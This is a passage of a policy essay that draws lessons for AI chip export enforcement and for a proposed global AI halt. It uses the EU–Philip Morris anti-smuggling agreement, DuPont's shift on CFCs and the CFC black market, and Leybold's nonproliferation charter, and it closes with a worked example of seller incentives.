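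Member states seized 116 million genuine PMI cigarettes in 2006 and 19 million in 2014, a fall of about 85%. Total cigarette seizures fell only 30% over roughly the same period. The Commission concluded that the agreement had met its aim, though it could not prove that the agreement caused the fall in PMI seizures. It also said that information from PMI had led to arrests and helped to close illegal factories.

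The timing makes it hard to give the agreement all the credit. Seizures of PMI's cigarettes did not fall steadily after 2004. They reached 123 million in 2009 and then dropped by more than half in a year. The largest change in the trade came before the agreement, when American cigarette exports to Antwerp fell from 49 billion in 1997 to 3 billion in 2001 while European investigators were closing in. Joossens and Raw's explanation seems the most likely. They think that the investigations and the threat of a lawsuit changed the companies' calculation, and that the contract then made the change last.

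Critics also doubt the seizure figures. *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* (Joossens, Gilmore and colleagues, 2015) examined PMI's contract and three later ones, with Japan Tobacco, BAT and Imperial. The companies themselves examined seized cigarettes and reported whether they were genuine or counterfeit. They had to pay only for genuine ones, and they classed 78% as counterfeit. PMI put the figure for its own brands at 92% in 2011, but a study it commissioned found that only 16% of the illicit Philip Morris cigarettes that Europeans smoked were counterfeit.

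Counterfeiters may simply ship larger loads, which customs officers are more likely to report. The Commission replied that one large member state had checked 124 of the companies' findings and found no errors. That is reassuring, but 124 is a small sample from thousands of seizures. The Commission also set up its own testing laboratory only at the end of the agreement.

Smugglers could also avoid triggering a payment from the cigarette maker by carrying fewer cigarettes. The average seizure in Poland in 2011 was about 5,200 cigarettes, a tenth of the minimum for a payment.

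Joossens and colleagues calculate that the four companies' seizure payments came to 0.08% of the tax that European governments lost to smuggling. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the losses include cigarettes that none of the four made, and the payments would also be tiny if the companies had stopped supplying smugglers altogether.

The agreement did not shrink the black market as a whole. Smugglers turned to "cheap whites", little-known brands that factories outside the EU make largely for smuggling. The research firm Euromonitor estimated the illicit trade at 64 billion cigarettes a year around 2010 and 66 billion five years later, while legal sales fell. In PMI's defence, it had promised to control only its own cigarettes.

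It is harder to measure whether the agreement bought influence, as critics charged. Governments had just agreed, in a World Health Organization (WHO) treaty, to protect health policy from the tobacco industry, and the contracts brought the companies into regular meetings with anti-fraud officials. BAT and Imperial promised $500m between them, although the EU was not suing either. Michel Petite, who signed PMI's agreement as head of the Commission's legal service, later worked for PMI at a law firm, according to Joossens and colleagues. None of this shows that officials went easy on smuggling. But two full-time OLAF staff handled all four agreements, and the Commission admitted that it had "underinvested" in checking whether PMI kept its side of the contract.

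### The end of the agreement and the WHO protocol

The European Parliament (2016) adopted a resolution on the agreement in March 2016 by 414 votes to 214, and the Commission let the agreement expire in July. Kristalina Georgieva, the commissioner responsible, said it had reduced PMI contraband but not the total illicit supply, according to Agence Europe's *Commission confirms end of agreement with Philip Morris* (2016). She expected two newer laws to give governments better tools against the illicit trade.

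One was an EU directive that covers every manufacturer. Since 2019 it has required a unique code on each cigarette pack, and each business records the pack as it passes from the factory to the last stop before the shop. The other was the WHO's Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, which countries adopted in 2012 and took effect in 2018. It requires members to set up tracking systems under government control, and has rules on checking customers and preventing money laundering. It has no compulsory payments for seized goods, which under PMI's contract had made smuggling expensive for the manufacturer without any proof of guilt.

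The protocol had 71 parties by November 2025 (Tobacco Asia, *Countries strengthen illicit trade fight*). At their 2024 meeting, members called for faster work on tracking and warned each other about industry attempts to weaken the treaty (GATC, *MOP4 at a glance*, 2025). Tracking also stops at the border of any country that does not do it. Kenkel and Phillips (2026), in *Illegal markets for cigarettes and e-cigarettes*, point out that a national system can show that a pack never registered there is illegal, but not where it came from. They estimate that about 10% of the cigarettes consumed worldwide are illegal, much the same as in the 1990s.

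### A charge on each diverted chip

Under US export rules, a chip seller can be better off not looking into a doubtful customer. PMI's contract removed any such advantage for the cigarette maker. The company owed the same amount whether it had been careless, deceived or complicit, so learning more about its customers could only save it money.

A similar charge on chips would fit the seller's incentive test because it would raise the cost of diversion without requiring proof of intent. But it couldn't copy the European formula, because the tax on a cigarette is several times the manufacturer's profit, while the 25% tariff on a licensed H200 is well below Nvidia's profit. If Nvidia earned $20,000 on each diverted chip and investigators identified one in four, the charge would have to exceed $80,000 per identified chip to make the sales unprofitable. In a shortage, a much smaller charge would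 be enough because Nvidia could sell the same chips to other buyers.

Finding the chips is a bigger obstacle. European officers seized cigarettes in Europe, but American officers cannot search data centres in Shenzhen. The charge would therefore have to apply to chips that a seller can't account for, which is practical only with location checks or surprise counts. Broken chips would need an exemption, perhaps if the owner returns them, much as PMI could avoid payment by proving that cigarettes had been stolen. The charge should also be lower when the seller reports the loss first, because otherwise the seller would have a reason to hide it. Nvidia would probably pass the risk on by demanding large deposits from neoclouds it didn't know well, which would be useful but hard on small, honest ones.

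In other ways, chips are easier to police than cigarettes. Four companies made over 80% of the cigarettes that Europeans bought legally, and Nvidia's position in AI chips is stronger still. Every recent chip has its own key that proves its identity, so a seller would struggle to dismiss a genuine one as counterfeit. A chip also costs thousands of dollars and works for years, so a seller can afford to check on it repeatedly, whereas a pack of cigarettes is cheap, fits in a pocket and is gone within days.

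Most cigarette smugglers are avoiding tax, though, while chip smugglers are getting around a prohibition. A government can weaken cigarette smuggling by narrowing price differences with its neighbours, and a payment equal to the lost tax roughly makes up for the damage. No payment from Nvidia would undo the training of a military model. BAT's trade into China is a closer parallel, because the obstacle there was a closed market.

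If Nvidia alone had to pay, smugglers would look for other suppliers, as they did when Marlboros became harder to get. They would have far fewer to choose from than cigarette smugglers did, because very few companies can make a competitive AI chip, but the charge would still have to cover AMD and the server makers. This option wasn't available for cheap whites, because their manufacturers typically had no legal sales in Europe and the EU therefore had no market access to bargain with.

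## CFC producers and uranium-enrichment suppliers under bans and tight controls

Cigarette makers always had lawful sales to protect, because cigarettes stayed legal while governments fought the smugglers. Producers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and air conditioners, had to stop making them for most uses in the 1990s, and DuPont, the largest producer, came to support the ban. In the same years the German company Leybold, whose vacuum equipment had turned up in secret nuclear programmes, began refusing orders that German law allowed it to fill. Chip companies have mostly tried to keep the kind of sales that DuPont and Leybold gave up.

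### DuPont's change of position

CFCs are stable and non-toxic, and in the 1980s they cost well under a dollar a pound. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that the gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, promised in 1975 to stop making them if reliable evidence showed they were dangerous. For the next decade it said the evidence was not strong enough.

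DuPont already had a possible replacement. According to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, the company had a quarter of the world CFC market when it identified the chlorine-free gas HFC-134a as a substitute in 1976, and it patented a way to make the gas in 1980. But HFC-134a cost several times as much as CFC-12, the gas used in car air conditioners, so few people would buy it while CFC-12 was on sale. Greenpeace claims in *Du Pont*, a hostile history of the company, that DuPont suspended its research on alternatives once Ronald Reagan took office because it no longer expected regulation.

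DuPont and the industry's lobby group first accepted an international limit on CFCs in the autumn of 1986. In the *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986), the company said that neither the market nor regulators had given it a reason to sell substitutes. With the right incentives, it said, substitutes could be available in volume in about five years. A year later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which froze CFC production and then halved use by the end of the century, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

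DuPont still resisted ending production completely. In February 1988 three US senators asked it to stop making CFCs, and on 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused. Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by the government, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3%. Three weeks after Heckert's refusal, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*.

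### Profit, science and customers

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers new chemical markets with better margins. DuPont had applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the Protocol, and in 1988 the head of its Freon division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market". Maxwell and Briscoe also give weight to the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation. An American law alone would have hurt DuPont while its European competitors kept selling CFCs, but a treaty would bind them too.

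Economists add that a limit on output can raise a producer's profit even without a new product. In an invented example, a company sells 100 million pounds of gas a year at 60 cents a pound, and each pound costs 50 cents to make, so its profit is $10m. If a treaty halves its output and the shortage pushes the price up to $1.20, the company earns 70 cents on each of 50 million pounds, or $35m. The US Environmental Protection Agency thought that producers might gain billions of dollars this way. Congress took back much of the windfall with a tax, which reached $5.35 a pound on CFC-12 in 1995.

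Profit explains why DuPont could afford to change its mind, but not when it did. Its patents and costs were the same at the end of March 1988 as on the day Heckert wrote his letter. In between, the United States ratified the Protocol and the panel published its finding, which made DuPont's 1975 promise very awkward to ignore. Making CFCs was legal, so DuPont had no criminal case to fear, and public embarrassment probably determined the timing.

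Falkner (2005) thinks that accounts of the Montreal Protocol focus too much on the years before 1987 and on the chemical companies. He calls the 1987 agreement partial and in many ways unsatisfactory, and gives much of the credit for later progress to the industries that used CFCs. Makers of foam food containers, for example, announced in April 1988 that they would stop using CFCs, and electronics companies later found ways to clean circuit boards without them. If Falkner is right, the ban succeeded partly because customers found they could do without CFCs.

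The INSEAD business school case study *DuPont's Choice* (2026) credits a combination of science, innovation and public–private engagement, and asks why DuPont had not used them in the early 1970s. DuPont's 1986 statement partly answers this for the decade after 1976. The company had a substitute for most of that time, but the substitute had almost no buyers until governments restricted the cheaper gas.

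DuPont also had little to lose. CFCs brought in about $600m a year, roughly 2% of its revenue.

### The black market in CFC-12

Governments later brought the deadline forward, and rich countries had to end CFC production for most uses by January 1996. DuPont had planned to stop a year earlier, but the EPA asked it to continue through 1995 so that owners of older cars would not run short. Tens of millions of American cars still had air conditioners built for CFC-12. After the deadline, garages could sell only old stocks and recycled gas, and the price rose.

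Smugglers bought CFC-12 abroad for as little as $2 a pound and sold it for up to ten times that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*, which reported a nationwide crackdown in January 1997. A car's air conditioner needs only two or three pounds, so refilling an old one with smuggled gas cost perhaps $40 to $60, while converting it to HFC-134a could cost several hundred dollars. EPA head Carol Browner complained that illegal gas was delaying the switch to HFC-134a, the Minnesota Daily reported.

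The first known indictment for CFC smuggling under the Clean Air Act came in January 1995, when a Miami grand jury charged two people with smuggling 100 tons. The Justice Department said scarcity and the tax on CFCs had created the black market (*Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs*). The following year, after Costa Rica extradited him, Miami resident Bruce Burrell pleaded guilty to smuggling 285 tons (Zagaris 1996, *Miami Person Pleads Guilty in Smuggling CFCs*). At the 1995 rate, the tax on 285 tons would have been about $3m.

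Smaller operators were still trying to smuggle CFCs in 2000. One man hid about 90 cylinders in false compartments on a boat, according to EPA's *Florida Man Pleads Guilty to CFC Smuggling Charges* (2000). In a related case, two defendants each faced up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. O'Meara writes in *Europe's illegal trade in ozone-altering substances* that American police had arrested scores of smugglers since the government set up a task force in 1994, while European police were only beginning to look for them. The UN Environment Programme later estimated that illegal trade had reached 12% to 20% of world trade in ozone-depleting chemicals by 1996.

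DuPont had a reason to help customs, because a driver who bought smuggled CFC-12 put off buying HFC-134a. There is little public evidence that it or other producers did much. The EPA credited one Florida case to its own investigators and the Customs Service, and a city marine patrol caught the boat with the false compartments. Companies may have passed on unrecorded tips, but they could not have offered customs much more, since gas carries no serial number and most of the smuggled supply came from factories that DuPont did not own.

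### Exemptions and where the gas came from

The Protocol left several kinds of production and trade legal after 1996:

- Developing countries could go on making and using CFCs until 2010.
- Factories in rich countries could make limited amounts for developing countries, for a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers, and as raw material for other chemicals.
- Companies could trade recycled gas.

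Some of the smuggled gas came through these exemptions. Officials named Russia, China, India, Australia and Britain among the sources. Factories in China and India were producing legally, and the crime was importing the gas into the United States. The origin of the gas from Britain and Australia is less clear. It may have been old stock, gas in transit, or production meant for developing countries. Smugglers also labelled new gas as recycled, which inspectors struggled to disprove because a chemist can't easily tell clean recycled gas from new. Russia missed its own deadline by several years, so some of its gas was made in breach of the treaty.

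A smuggler could use a lawful destination as cover. EPA's *Two Texas Men Admit to CFC Smuggling* (1998) describes two Brownsville men who helped bring 1,200 30-pound cylinders of CFC-12 from Russia in 1995. The gas was supposed to go on to Mexico, which could still import it, but a truck took it to Long Island, where it was worth about $720,000, or $20 a pound. At the $2 a pound that officials quoted two years later, it would have cost $72,000. Servers sold to Malaysia that end up in Shenzhen likewise have a legal declared buyer and an illegal real one.

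Despite the smuggling, the ban largely worked. The Protocol has ended 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). When CFC-11 production resumed in the 2010s, scientists noticed the extra gas in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China. Governments could therefore catch a large producer without help from any company. Air sampling can't detect AI chips, so enforcement of chip rules depends more on what sellers know.

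### Why a chip seller is in a different position

A producer will support a ban if it expects to dominate the market for whatever comes next. DuPont could sell a more expensive gas to its CFC customers. Nvidia's closest equivalent has been the H20, a weaker chip for China that it sold for less than the H100. Nobody has an obvious lawful substitute for a banned AI chip, let alone one that Nvidia could sell at a higher price. Makers of foam cups found other ways to make cups, but an AI developer that needs enormous amounts of computing power has no other source.

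Losing advanced chip sales would also matter much more to Nvidia than losing CFCs did to DuPont. Data-centre products bring in roughly nine-tenths of Nvidia's revenue, while CFCs brought in 2% of DuPont's.

Even in DuPont's favourable position, its reason to fight smugglers was mainly that they were selling other companies' gas. It earned nothing on a smuggled cylinder and lost a sale of HFC-134a. Nvidia has usually been paid in full for a smuggled chip, so it has much less reason to oppose smuggling. Since there is little evidence that producers with DuPont's incentives helped customs, a ban on chips would probably not make Nvidia eager to report smugglers just by making its old products illegal.

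The CFC ban offers one encouraging precedent. DuPont had publicly promised to act on a certain kind of evidence, and when that evidence arrived, it had weeks to decide whether to honor its promise or continue selling CFCs. A chip company would face the same choice if it promised to stop supplying a country once diversion there passed a stated level, but Nvidia has made no promise that specific.

### Leybold's nuclear customers

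Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. To raise the share, engineers turn uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it through thousands of linked centrifuges. The plants need special pumps, furnaces and welding machines, most of which also have ordinary industrial uses.

Leybold, then called Leybold-Heraeus, supplied pumps to the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a contractor to that plant before he went home in 1975 to run Pakistan's enrichment programme with stolen designs and a list of suppliers. He already knew Gotthard Lerch, who handled the Almelo pumps at Leybold. Ricke's study of German exports to Pakistan, *Der Aufstieg Pakistans zur Atommacht und der Beitrag deutscher Unternehmen* (2012), reports that Lerch and a colleague, Otto Heilingbrunner, had a Swiss firm build equipment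 for heating and collecting the uranium gas, and that the equipment then went to Pakistan through France.

German investigators searched Leybold's offices on 27 April 1987, the day before a magazine was due to publish the story. Switzerland refused to help with charges under export law, so prosecutors used a law against unfair competition instead. A Cologne court acquitted both men in 1992 because prosecutors could not prove that the men had taken documents to Switzerland without permission and for their own benefit. In 2008 another German court sentenced one of them, Lerch, to five years for his part in Khan's later smuggling network.

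Sellers faced light penalties, with a maximum sentence of three years for an export offence. Albrecht Migule, a Freiburg businessman, shipped a complete uranium hexafluoride factory to Pakistan in 62 consignments, under contracts worth about 15m Deutschmarks (DM). In 1985 a court gave him a suspended sentence of eight months and made him pay DM30,000, about 0.2% of the contracts' value.

Leybold also sold to Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors linked two of its welding machines to Iraq's secret centrifuge programme, and a US prosecutor began a criminal investigation into a third that Leybold's American subsidiary had exported. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear smuggling, concluded from an Iraqi official's trip report that Leybold staff had apparently known Iraq wanted a foundry from them to make uranium metal for weapons, and may not have cared. Iraq did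 not buy the foundry. According to Albright's *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* (2002), Leybold has always denied knowingly helping a weapons programme, and investigations in Germany and the United States led to no convictions.

Germany tightened its law in steps from about 1990, mainly because of the discovery that a German businessman had built a poison-gas factory for Libya at Rabta. The new rules covered unlisted goods if the exporter knew they were for weapons, and required every exporter to name a senior executive who would be personally responsible for violations. The maximum sentence is now 15 years in the worst cases. In 2005 a Munich court sentenced a dealer known as Rainer V. to seven years and three months for supplying Pakistan, the longest German sentence for such an offence when Ricke wrote. The equipment was worth about €400,000 according to the Pakistani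 newspaper Dawn, far less than Migule's factory.

### The charter

Leybold replaced its top managers in October 1990. It also dismissed some staff, including one very senior official. In March 1992 its board adopted a charter that put stopping the spread of nuclear weapons ahead of commercial interests. Leybold would refuse even a lawful export if it had reason to believe the customer would use it for nuclear weapons or the missiles to carry them. The policy also applied to its subsidiaries and to domestic sales that might be diverted.

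A central office then had to approve each sensitive order. Its forms included 26 questions about the customer, such as whether an intermediary was involved, whether the payment terms were suspiciously generous, and whether the customer kept Leybold's staff out of other parts of its plant. The shipping department could not release a product without the office's signature. By 1993 the office had handled about 3,500 cases and refused many of them.

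Some refusals cost Leybold money. It told an Israeli nuclear research centre that it would no longer supply spare parts for about 100 pumps the centre had bought over 20 years. It also declined to start up a furnace it had already delivered to India, and had to pay India a substantial penalty for breaking the contract. When Leybold refused to sell India an item, India tried to buy it through a trading company in Bangkok, and a request then came from a firm in Moscow. Leybold's export office matched both requests to the original order and turned them down.

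There is more evidence that Leybold refused suspicious buyers than that it reported them. Its policy was to consult German and American officials whenever it had doubts about a customer. *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* (Albright and Gray, 1993) mentions unnamed companies that tipped off governments and took part in sting operations.

In October 2006 a Pakistani trading company sent identical inquiries for vacuum pumps to several sales agents of a large European manufacturer, and a Dubai company repeated one of them to offices in Germany and Singapore. Each agent saw only one ordinary request, for goods that were often not on any control list. The manufacturer's export office saw all the requests together, told the agents not to reply, and notified the authorities. *Detecting the Barrage Approach to Illicit Procurement* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009) describes the case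 without naming the manufacturer.

Other companies seem to have been less forthcoming. In *Global Trade Control*, Wirtz (2011), head of trade control at Oerlikon, the Swiss group that then owned Leybold, warned that many firms receive sensitive inquiries and take no further action. He wanted companies to be able to report in full confidence, preferably to an agency with no legal duty to investigate. Germany had tightened its law two decades earlier, so the threat of prison had led many exporters to refuse suspicious orders but not to report them.

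### Fear, shame and the other markets

Leybold cut off some countries without having a new product to sell them instead. Fear of prosecution played a part in its decision, because the chief executive was now personally responsible for the company's exports. But the new managers arrived when Germany had only begun to change its law, and the law didn't require them to refuse licensed orders.

American pressure and lost sales probably explain more. Officials at the Pentagon and the CIA had openly criticised Leybold, and US authorities "strongly advised" it against starting up the Indian furnace. The Christian Science Monitor's *Alleged Nuclear Exports* had listed Leybold among German suppliers. Leybold's managers said that such reports had cost them significant business in Japan and the United States, so the scandal had made sales to Pakistan a threat to a larger legal market. Under the charter,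 Leybold refused orders worth tens of millions of marks, but its managers expected to earn more than that elsewhere.

Albright presents Leybold as a model for other companies, though he relies heavily on Leybold's managers and documents. Some American officials thought the company's conversion hypocritical. Ricke gives most of the credit for Germany's improvement to the government, which wrote stronger laws, hired more staff and made its agencies share information. Both accounts can be right, because the government made violations riskier for the average exporter, while Leybold went further than the law required after getting more bad publicity than most companies.

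Leybold's restraint did not end the trade. BASIC's *Germany* noted that in 2007 German prosecutors were investigating about 50 companies suspected of smuggling technology to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant. Albright told a 2010 meeting, summarised by Carnegie (2010), that most of Khan's suppliers had not known what they were supplying and that few of those involved were punished. In *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013) thought the problem was getting worse as more countries learned to make the equipment. In 2017 Leybold was still asking buyers for a signed statement of end use. Its *Declaration of the Enduser* (2017) said that the charter remained in force and that buyers were still trying to get parts through third parties.

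### Leybold's rules applied to chips

A chip seller could adopt Leybold's rules at less cost than Leybold did. Leybold lost the revenue from each order it refused, but during a shortage Nvidia can sell the same chips to another buyer. One of Leybold's questions was whether a customer restricted access to parts of its plant, as Nvidia's inspectors found at Megaspeed. Leybold's charter also bound its subsidiaries and sales agents, so a refused buyer could not simply try another Leybold office. Nvidia's "no sell" list, however, did not stop Megaspeed from buying through Aivres.

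Nvidia would also achieve more by refusing sales than Leybold did, because buyers Leybold turned away had more alternative suppliers than AI chip buyers have.

Unlike Leybold, Nvidia has not had customers who would punish it for a scandal. Leybold's buyers in Japan and the United States could take their business elsewhere, and some did. Nvidia's biggest customers are American cloud and AI companies that want more of its chips than they can get, and none has threatened to leave over smuggling. Only governments have put Nvidia's legal sales at risk, as Washington did in November 2026 when it imposed licence requirements on five countries.

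Leybold's managers also often could not find out which trading companies were fronts, because the German and American governments had no central list and kept much of what they knew secret. A strict seller of chips would face the same problem. The Commerce Department suspected Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia kept selling to it until June 2025.

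## What a global halt on AI would leave chip sellers to protect

Under the most detailed plan for a global halt on advanced AI, chip sellers would still be selling chips, and they would have something close to the official list that Leybold's managers lacked, because governments would register every site that may hold AI chips in quantity. The plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI argues that superintelligence, AI much better than people at every kind of thinking, would probably kill everyone if anybody built it with today's methods. No government has taken up the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political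 will doesn't exist yet.

### Limits on training

The draft limits training by counting FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs while making a model. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to further train an existing one. Anyone planning a run above 10²² would have to submit the code and data beforehand, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run.

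These limits are low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, three times the maximum, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. But the limits apply only to training, so companies could keep running existing models, which takes a great many chips. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of the chips altogether, which would give the world more warning if a country broke the treaty, but decided that the extra warning was not clearly worth losing the use of existing AI.

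### Rules for chips and their sale

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government had declared to a new international body, the Coalition Technical Body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a single eight-chip Blackwell server exceeds that limit on computing power. Governments would have 120 days to send the body a register of these chips, with their locations and any serial numbers, and would update it every 90 days. To move chips, they would have to request the body's approval two weeks ahead. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, and nobody could resell its parts without permission.

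Owners would keep their chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly carry on in the same buildings, with inspectors and cameras added. Owners of fewer than 1,000 would have to move them into larger facilities and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory until it was installed in a declared facility. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Technical Body would track every sale, with a presumption of approval for sales within and between member countries and of denial for sales to anyone else. A council, at first only the United States and China, could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, leaving enough to replace ageing ones and allow "modest expansion for approved applications". Companies could no longer design more powerful or more efficient AI chips.

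China would be a founding member, so the treaty would by default allow Nvidia to sell there. The United States could presumably keep its own export controls, but they would be harder to justify once American inspectors were inside Chinese data centres. The halt could reopen a market that Nvidia spent four years trying to keep.

### Designs that end sales and designs that do not

A global halt would therefore not necessarily remove the legal market. Later versions of MIRI's plan keep it too. The May 2026 summary keeps the same training limits and would require, "at minimum", tracking and approval of chip sales. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the paper in conference proceedings that July. In August their co-author Peter Barnett restated the plan in *The Closing Window* (2026), writing that companies could run existing models and that only monitored data centres would receive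 new chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight plans for international AI agreements. Two of them, including MIRI's, call for caps on chip production, and none lists an outright ban on sales.

Scher and colleagues say that, as a fallback, governments could ban AI chip production altogether if they could not monitor it or prevent smuggling. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) includes factory shutdowns, which satellites could verify, among the options for controlling production.

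The market could also shrink if a halt comes late. Scher and colleagues wrote that AI models in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Models have improved a great deal since. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must also monitor what chips are used for, even in small clusters, and that this may prove too hard. Chips whose use inspectors could not verify would have to be switched off, which would reduce demand for them.

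Even under the permissive plan, the lawful market would be much smaller than today's. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If a chip lasts five years, which is a guess, owners would replace about 4 million a year. At $30,000 each, those sales would bring in $120bn a year for all makers combined, roughly what Nvidia alone now takes in each quarter. Buyers would also lose their usual reason for replacing chips early, since no better ones would be coming out. But $120bn a year is still a large market, and a seller would not want to lose its share.

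### The seller's sums under three regimes

The table shows when it would pay the same invented seller to police its customers under country-based controls like today's, a training halt with monitored sales, and a ban on sales. In each case, checks lower the chance of punishment by ten percentage points, so they pay only if the punishment is at least ten times the total cost.

| Invented figures, $bn | Country-based controls | Halt with monitored sales | Ban on sales |
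|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on diverted units | 0 | 0 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| Lawful profit lost through checks | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cost of checking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| Punishment needed | 21 | 3 | 14 to 28 |
| Punishment the seller might believe in | 1 | 20 | 5 |

Under country-based controls, while chips are scarce, a seller would need to face a $21bn punishment for strict checks to be worthwhile, but it expects a fine of perhaps $1bn. The government could do far more damage by closing a market, but sellers have reason to doubt that it will. In March 2026 officials drafted a rule that would have required American permission for nearly all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Two months earlier they had reopened sales of the H200 to China. *A Changing Export Control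 Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, said January's developments sent "mixed signals" about what Washington wanted.

A halt with monitored sales changes the second row most, because every buyer in every member country has to accept inspectors, and a customer who dislikes one seller's checks gains nothing by going to another. The cost of checking may double because the seller has to follow each chip to its site, but the total is only $0.3bn. The profit on diverted units stays at zero if the council caps production low enough to keep chips scarce. Without a cap, a fall in demand might leave the seller with spare chips, and each diverted chip would be an extra sale. That would bring back the old $1bn for diverted units and raise the punishment needed to $13bn.

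The seller also has a lot to lose. If its lawful profit after the halt were $20bn a year, it could lose that much if the Technical Body refused its sales for a year. In MIRI's draft, the Technical Body has to authorise every sale, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. If Nvidia's chips kept disappearing, China could presumably hold up Nvidia's sales without American consent, and the United States could do the same to Huawei. This threat is more believable than a fine that the seller's own government would have to impose. But either country could also abuse its veto by holding up a competitor's sales as a bargaining tactic.

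If governments ban sales completely, the seller has no lawful customers for checks to drive away, but it also has no lawful business to lose by dealing with smugglers. It no longer has orders to screen, but it still has warehouses, returned machines, old records and staff. Suppose it is holding chips that it would have sold for $1.3bn, at a profit of $1bn. It has already paid to make them and can't sell them lawfully, so anything a smuggler pays is gain. That would be $1.3bn at the ordinary price, or $2.7bn if the black market pays about double.

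The punishment would have to be $14bn to $28bn to outweigh that. A company with only $5bn left would lose no more from a $28bn fine than from a $5bn one, so guarding the stock would be worth only $0.5bn to it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

Few of the companies that matter would become that poor immediately. Nvidia earns about a tenth of its revenue outside data centres, which at its present pace is still some $46bn a year, although a ban might also cover its gaming cards. Dell, HPE and Lenovo also sell ordinary computers. Supermicro, the neoclouds and small distributors are more exposed. A large company would rarely decide to sell banned stock. The greater danger is that a sales manager or an insolvent subsidiary would sell it, and that head office would have little reason to check.

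### Why sellers might help more

Few writers on a halt have asked what chip sellers would want. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly leave out commercial problems, and Scher and colleagues say more about the records sellers would have to hand over than about why sellers would do so willingly. Most of the case that sellers would cooperate better under a halt is therefore inference from how they behave now.

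The main advantage of a global halt is that a strict seller would no longer lose business to a lax one. Jensen Huang argues that Huawei will fill any gap Nvidia leaves in China. He said in a podcast interview that, thanks to Huawei, the computing power to train a leading model was "abundantly available in China". Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* replied that if Chinese chips really competed with Nvidia's, Nvidia would not be missing a huge opportunity there.

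Huawei's output also falls far short of demand. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a leading model and could get 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. The argument is therefore weak even under present controls, and Nvidia could not make it at all under a global halt, because inspectors would also be counting chips in Huawei's factories. Similarly, DuPont found it easier to accept limits on CFCs when the limits also applied to its European competitors.

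Sellers would also have fewer buyers to check, and each check would be simpler. Today a salesperson has to decide whether a new company in Kuala Lumpur looks suspicious. Under MIRI's draft, the salesperson would ask whether the delivery address is a declared facility. An estate agency in Tampa that ordered supercomputers would fail that test, whatever its paperwork looked like. Barnett would have governments limit direct sales to small buyers now and steer them toward renting from large cloud companies. That would cut out many shell companies, and few lawful users would lose access to computing power.

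A ban on sales would also give a chip seller less reason to tell reporters that diversion was "farfetched", since the company would have no licences to win.

That benefit is doubtful if monitored sales continue. Under the draft, production must stop wherever inspectors can't track the chips, so a maker that reported a lost shipment might be giving them grounds to close its factory. It would have a stronger reason to hide the loss than Nvidia has had so far. Governments could address this by promising to let a factory stay open if the company reported the loss within days, and to close it if inspectors found the loss first.

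### Why they might help less

The trouble could start before the halt. Barnett expects governments to stockpile chips if they see a ban coming, and private buyers would presumably do the same. Sellers would then get their largest orders when customers had the most to hide, and they would have a strong incentive to ship quickly. The alleged rush of Supermicro servers to China just before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect may have been a small example.

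Any chips still unsold when a ban began would become a temptation. Black-market prices would rise, as CFC-12 prices did after 1996. Anyone who wanted an unmonitored data centre would have no legal way to get one, not even by renting.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", which is milder than a global halt, and lists "diversion incentives" among the agreement's drawbacks. It argues that export controls already create these incentives and that the diversion so far is "relatively small and insignificant". The second claim is hard to accept now that Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI computing power.

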